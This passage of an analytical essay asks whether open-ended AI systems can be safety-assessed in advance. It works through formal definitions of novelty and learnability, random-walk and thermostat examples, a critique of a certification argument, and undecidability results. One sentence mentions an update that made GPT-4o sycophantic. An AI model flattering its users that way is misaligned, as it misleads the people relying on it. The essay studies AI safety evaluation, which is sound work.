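Memory also gives evaluators much more to test. If a chatbot keeps separate notes on each of its million users, it gradually becomes a million slightly different systems. Tests run with an empty memory describe all of these systems on the first day, but perhaps few of them after a year. *Agents of Chaos*, a report on agents that can alter their own state, finds that existing safety tests are often too constrained to match real use.

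Changes also accumulate through regular updates, since developers often build a new version on the last one and train it partly on users' reactions, as OpenAI did with the sycophantic GPT-4o. But a company can test each update before releasing it, whereas a chatbot's memory changes a little with each conversation, and no one approves the result. Developers could treat memory more like an update by testing copies of the chatbot with long, realistic histories and saving earlier states of the memory, so that they can restore one that still passes the tests.

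## Whether endless novelty rules out assessment in principle

Evaluators can use retesting, isolation and saved copies of a chatbot's memory, though all three take time and money. A stronger argument against open-ended systems is that no amount of testing is enough, because no one can judge in advance a system that never stops producing surprises. This argument relies on definitions and proofs, most of which are too weak to support it.

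### Novelty and learnability in symbols

Hughes and colleagues imagine an observer who sees a system's outputs one at a time and tries to predict later ones. Let ℓ(t, T) be her error in predicting output number T when she has seen only the first t outputs, and let E stand for the average over chance. The system is novel to her if

for every t and every T > t, there is a T′ > T with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

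In words, if she stops learning at any point and picks any future output, there is a later one that she would predict even worse. The system is learnable if

for all t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

This means that seeing more of the earlier outputs always improves her prediction of a later one. A system is open-ended for her if it meets both conditions.

A television showing random noise is learnable but doesn't stay novel. The observer gradually learns that every pattern of dots is equally likely. She still can't predict the next picture, but the television is no longer novel because her average error has stopped growing. If someone keeps switching it to a new and arbitrary kind of noise, each switch can surprise her, but the television is not learnable because the earlier channels don't help her predict the next one.

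Hughes and colleagues do not count a language model trained on fixed data as open-ended, because they liken it to the plain noisy television. Once an observer had learned the patterns in its training text, the model's answers would still vary by chance, like the television's dots, but would not become harder to predict.

Apart from people's limited memories and developers' retraining, they allow one more exception to the view that a language model is not open-ended. A model's answer depends on the text it receives, called its context. Someone could keep changing the context and use an outside check to select the new combinations of ideas that work. The model and the check together might then be open-ended. So whether a language model counts as open-ended can depend on what people build around it.

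They also distinguish systems that stay open-ended forever from those that are open-ended only for a limited time. AdA, a program that learned to solve tasks in a simulated world with 25 billion task variants, began to run out of novelty after about a month of training. POET invents obstacle courses along with agents to cross them, and its novelty will level off once the agents can handle every possible terrain. An argument that assumes endless novelty does not strictly apply to either system.

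### Unpredictable totals and temperatures

Neither condition is about harm. A random walk, a much simpler system than any that Hughes and colleagues discuss, shows how much this matters. A counter starts at zero. At each step, the system tosses a coin, adds 1 for heads or subtracts 1 for tails, and outputs the new total.

The observer's best prediction of any later total is the latest one she has seen. If she measures her error as the squared difference between her prediction and the actual total, her expected error for output T after seeing t outputs is T − t, because each unseen toss adds 1. If she has seen no outputs, her expected error is 100 for output 100 and larger for every later output. If she has seen the first 90, her expected error for output 100 is 10. The random walk therefore meets both conditions indefinitely.

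If a total is harmful when it is more than 30 away from zero, the chance of harm is 0.18 per cent at step 100 and about 30 per cent at step 900. If a total is harmful whenever it is above zero, the chance is 46 per cent at step 100 and 49 per cent at step 900, and it never rises above half at later even-numbered steps. The outputs are equally unpredictable in both cases. Unpredictability raises the risk only if harm depends on the quantity that drifts, which here is the total's distance from zero.

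When a single occurrence would be catastrophic, the evaluator should ask whether the total will *ever* go beyond 30. The chance of this is about 0.4 per cent within 100 steps and 60 per cent within 900, and given unlimited time it is certain to happen. She could not honestly approve this system to run forever. But she can work all this out before the first toss, without predicting any individual toss, so the system can be assessed in advance even though it is unsafe to run for long.

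Another system meets the same conditions and is safe forever. Suppose a room starts at the temperature set on its thermostat. Each day, the gap between them is halved, and then a coin toss adds or subtracts one degree. When the observer predicts the gap, her expected squared error is 1 for one day ahead, 1.25 for two days and 1.3125 for three, and it keeps rising towards 4/3 without reaching it. Her prediction for any given future day always improves as she watches for longer. With a perfect thermometer, she would never see the same gap twice.

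But the gap always stays below two degrees, because halving a number below two and adding one gives another number below two. If the pipes freeze only when the room is five degrees too cold, the evaluator can guarantee on the first day that they will never freeze. Endless novelty, as Hughes and colleagues define it, therefore does not rule out assessment in advance.

One could fairly object that a heated room is not open-ended in any interesting sense. That is an objection to the definition, and anyone who raises it needs a stronger definition before arguing that open-endedness is dangerous. The field has not agreed on one. *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* (2026) still describes open-endedness as lacking a rigorous definition. Banzhaf, Baumgaertner and colleagues (2016) reviewed the alternatives in *Defining and Simulating Open-Ended Novelty* and concluded that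 continual novelty seems necessary but not sufficient for open-endedness, while continually growing complexity seems sufficient but not necessary.

An open-ended system can keep surprising people without ever producing a particular harmful output, or without ever correcting a weakness that someone else can exploit. Hughes and colleagues do not claim that such a system will eventually try everything. They note that other researchers found strategies simple enough for amateurs to learn that beat copies of AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo. The program had kept producing new strategies without discovering these.

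### From surprise to risk

In a position paper that first appeared in 2025 as *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems*, Sheth and colleagues make the most formal attempt to connect novelty with danger. They adopt the two conditions and try to show that, under them, nobody can certify an open-ended system as safe.

They first assume that if the observer predicts one output worse than another, she must have given it a lower probability. This is correct for two particular outputs if her error is the cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the probability she gave to the output that appeared. They then infer that some later output will always have a lower probability *on average*, which does not follow.

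For example, suppose an observer always gives a probability of 0.5 to whatever appears as output 10, so her loss is 0.69. For output 20, she gives what appears a probability of 0.99 six times in ten and 0.01 the other four times. Her average loss is then 1.85, so output 20 is harder to predict by the definition's standard. But her average probability for it is about 0.6, which is higher than for output 10. A few bad misses raise the average loss a great deal but barely affect the average probability.

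They could easily repair this mistake by dropping the probabilities and arguing from the loss alone. Their condition for certifying a system has a more serious flaw. The condition limits the risk from later outputs, and they argue that an open-ended system will eventually exceed that limit. But they calculate the later risk from the evaluator's model at the time of certification, so if the calculated risk exceeds the limit, she already knows this when she decides whether to certify the system.

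Suppose she accepts a risk of at most 1 per cent that the random walk is more than 30 from zero at any given step. She can calculate at the start that the risk will pass this limit at around step 140. She could therefore assess the system in advance, for example by approving it for 100 steps but refusing to approve it for 1,000.

The greater danger for an evaluator is a risk that her model leaves out. Suppose that after step 50 the system begins adding or subtracting 2 instead of 1, and she does not know that it can do this. She calculates a risk of 0.18 per cent at step 100, but the true figure is about 5 per cent, nearly 30 times as high. Her estimate is wrong because the system changed the rule that produces its outputs, not because the coin tosses became harder to predict.

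A better version of the argument would therefore show that open-ended systems make the risk the evaluator calculates diverge from the risk people face. It would have to establish that the outputs drift in ways that affect harm, unlike the temperature of the room. It would also have to address learnability. By definition, every further output improves the evaluator's predictions, so she can keep correcting her estimates as the system runs. The argument would need to show that serious harm occurs before she corrects them, or that the corrections are too small to matter. The definition allows this, because it sets no minimum size for the improvement.

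These are factual claims about particular systems. The programs that stayed unsafe until somebody retested them give some support to these claims, but the definition of open-endedness cannot support them. Sheth and colleagues similarly accept that novelty and learnability alone do not establish the conclusion of a related argument about whether a system's goals stay aligned with human values.

The definition also leaves out one of the most worrying cases. Hughes and colleagues point out that a system would stop being open-ended for people if its outputs became so complex that people could learn nothing from them. Such a system would hardly be safer, and it might be much harder to assess than one that still met the definition.

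### Possibilities that nobody can list

In all these examples the evaluator knows what kinds of output are possible, such as whole-number totals or temperatures, so she can assign them probabilities even though she can't predict them. A deeper objection is that some systems produce kinds of things she has no category for, and she can't assign a probability to something she can't describe.

Banzhaf and colleagues classify novelty by how much an observer must change her description to account for it. Variation is a new value of something already in the description, such as a longer beak on a finch. Innovation requires adding something to the description, such as a new species or product. Emergence requires changing the concepts used to build descriptions, as when single cells first joined to form animals.

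Suppose the food inspector's form has one line for each dish. Adding more pepper to the stew is variation. A cured sausage is innovation if she has to add a section for foods eaten uncooked. If the program then starts recommending what to eat for a whole month, that is emergence, because her form has nowhere to record a diet. Every dish may be wholesome, yet a month of them could leave the cook short of vitamins.

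An event's category depends on the description the observer started with. If the inspector's form had included diets from the beginning, the monthly plan would have been less surprising. Banzhaf and colleagues give the example of a storm, which a physicist sees only as a large pattern in the air. Once a government classes it as a hurricane, it has a name and can trigger funding for rebuilding. Taylor, in *Evolutionary Innovations and Where to Find Them*, builds on their work and distinguishes exploratory, expansive and transformational open-endedness by how each relates to the space of behaviours that evolution searches.

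In *Open-Endedness*, Stepney and Beslon (2016) call a system open-ended if it can keep producing innovation or emergence. They discuss the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. A fixed rule determines each cell's next state from its neighbours. People who watch it soon start describing it in terms of gliders, which are patterns that travel across the grid, although the program contains no such concept and its code has not changed.

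Stepney and Beslon doubt that a program with fixed code can keep producing novelty endlessly, because it cannot directly use the new things that observers see in it. They suggest that a simulator might have to recognise a new kind of thing by itself and write new code to capture it, which in 2016 they called an open research question. Agents that write tools and store them for later use now do something similar, though the resulting novelty may not be endless.

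The most radical version of this objection comes from biology. Longo, Montévil and Kauffman (2012) argue in *No entailing laws, but enablement in the evolution of the biosphere* that nobody can state in advance the space of possibilities for evolution. They write that in evolution "we do not even know what *can* happen", whereas physicists can state the space of possibilities even when the number of particles varies at random, because they know what properties any extra particle could have.

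Longo and colleagues' main example is the swim bladder, which lets a fish hover at a chosen depth. It evolved from the lungs of early fish, after water got into some of the lungs and left a sac containing both water and air. Once swim bladders existed, a worm or bacterium could evolve to live only inside them, a way of life that nobody could have named beforehand. Longo and colleagues conclude that the possible uses of a body part have no definite number or order, so no algorithm could list them. They expect everyone to agree that we could not name all the new uses that evolution might find for parts of the human body in the next three million years.

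If they are right about evolution, their argument would also apply to many things besides open-ended AI. The chatbot's letter about a broken boiler might serve as a template for another tenant or as evidence in court, and nobody could list all its other possible uses either. If that made a thing impossible to assess, nobody could assess a chatbot or a kitchen knife. The argument therefore gives little support to the claim that open-ended systems pose a special problem.

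Still, the two kinds of system differ somewhat. Readers usually find the new uses for a chatbot's letter, and the chatbot itself doesn't change. An open-ended system can find a new use for its own earlier output and build on it, as evolution did with the lung. That makes it harder to know which possibilities will matter later.

But an evaluator does not always need to list everything a system might do in order to rule something out. Nobody can list all the even numbers, yet we can be sure that none above 2 is prime. Similarly, the owner of a sealed aquarium can't say what her fish might evolve into over a million years, but she can say that they won't eat animals outside the tank while the glass holds. Longo and colleagues do not deny that physics can explain an organ once it exists, so whatever evolves in the tank will still obey physical limits.

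A physical barrier is much less useful when the harm comes from what people do with an output, such as using it to make a new poison. If a system produces ideas, designs or text, an evaluator who relies on isolation also has to control who sees the outputs, but somebody must see them eventually for the system to be useful.

### What undecidability proves

A yes-or-no question is undecidable if no program can answer it correctly in every case. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will ever stop, is undecidable. *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution and Emergence* (Hernández-Orozco, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil, 2016) uses the halting problem to argue that truly open-ended evolution must be undecidable too.

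One formal analysis covers deterministic systems that compute one state after another and have infinitely many possible states. In this analysis, a state is adapted if a short program can work out the system's environment from it. An organism that reliably finds food would be an example, because the food's location can be worked out from its genes and the rules for using them.

They first try defining open-ended evolution as a process in which there is always a more complex state to come. By several common measures of complexity, a program that simply lists every string of zeros and ones in order meets this definition. They therefore propose a stronger condition, under which complexity also can't fall back very far. Under the measures they use, random strings and repetitive strings both count as simple, because neither has much structure.

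The main theorem is that no program can compute the times at which a system will be adapted if the system meets this stronger condition and keeps returning to adapted states. Any program that tries can identify only a limited number of those times.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a program could compute the time of the i-th adapted state for every i. The program and the number i would then be enough to describe that state. The program is the same for every state, so the structure it supplies is fixed. Infinitely many values of i have no pattern, and these measures do not count patternless information as complexity. There would therefore be infinitely many adapted states whose complexity grew no faster than the logarithm of the logarithm of i, which is impossible in a strongly open-ended system.

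This property is stronger than novelty and learnability, and heated rooms do not have it. But the theorem is about adaptation, and a system could become adapted at times that nobody can compute without ever doing anything dangerous. The requirement of infinitely many states also rules out any computer with a fixed amount of memory. No computer could run the one strongly open-ended system that Hernández-Orozco and colleagues construct, because that would require solving the halting problem.

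Their systems are also deterministic, so an evaluator can find out what one will do in its first 1,000 steps by running a copy in isolation before anyone uses the system. There may be no faster way to find out, and she would learn nothing certain about step 1,001. A real system that responds to users or searches the internet is harder to test this way, but the same is true of a chatbot.

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, applies more directly to safety. It concerns properties of what a program computes, rather than of how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no checking program can correctly tell, for every program, whether it has the property.

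No checker can determine, for every program, whether it will ever print a dangerous recipe. For any program P, we could write a second program that runs P with its output blocked and then prints the recipe. The second program prints the recipe if P stops, and prints nothing if P runs forever. A checker that worked on every program could therefore solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible.

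So no general method can certify every possible program. This limit applies to open-ended AI, but also to web browsers and spreadsheets, which people assess every day. The theorem does not imply that any particular program is impossible to judge. It also covers only methods that are always correct, while an evaluator often needs only a rough estimate of risk.

One difference in principle favours the special-problem view. If a chatbot limits the length of its requests and replies, the number of possible single exchanges is finite, so a being with enough time could check them all. A program that can run and expand its storage forever has no finite list of possibilities to check. This makes little difference in practice, because no evaluator can check 50,000¹⁰⁰ texts. The difference disappears if the chatbot can run programs and keep unlimited notes.

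Some questions about a system can be undecidable while others are easy to answer. No program can tell, for every pair of patterns in the Game of Life, whether one will ever turn into the other. But each cell's next state depends only on its current state and its immediate neighbours, so no pattern, including one nobody has seen, can affect anything more than 100 cells away within 100 steps.

### Limits that cover unseen outputs

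Rice's theorem rules out a checker that is right about every program, but it allows one that approves only programs it can prove safe and rejects all others. An evaluator can similarly refuse to approve systems that she doesn't understand well enough, although people then lose the use of any harmless ones she rejects.

The evaluator can also limit how far a system may move between tests. Suppose she checks the random walk every ten steps and shuts it down if its total is more than 20 from zero. The total changes by at most 1 at each step, so she can guarantee from the start that it will never be more than 30 from zero. But she will eventually have to shut it down, typically after several hundred steps, so this guarantee requires giving up endlessness.

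Sheth and colleagues suggest similar limits for real systems, such as a budget for how much successive outputs may differ in novelty or complexity, or a rule that keeps exploration close to behaviour already known to be safe. Either could serve the same purpose as the unit step if small changes in an output can cause only small changes in harm. That condition can fail, because the recipe that leaves out boiling the kidney beans could poison someone and would still pass almost any budget based on wording.

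Developers can also restrict what the system puts into its outputs. Suppose the recipe program may use only ingredients from an approved list, and the software adds an instruction to boil every dish for half an hour. If recipes can be any length, the program could still invent endless new dishes. The inspector can be sure that none will contain a poisonous mushroom or a raw sausage by examining only the list and the part of the program that enforces the two rules.

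Her guarantee covers the hazards she had in mind when she approved the rules. Long boiling also destroys much of the vitamin C in food, so someone who ate nothing but these dishes for months could develop scurvy. She could prevent that with another rule about what people eat over a month, but she would first have to think of diet as a possible hazard.
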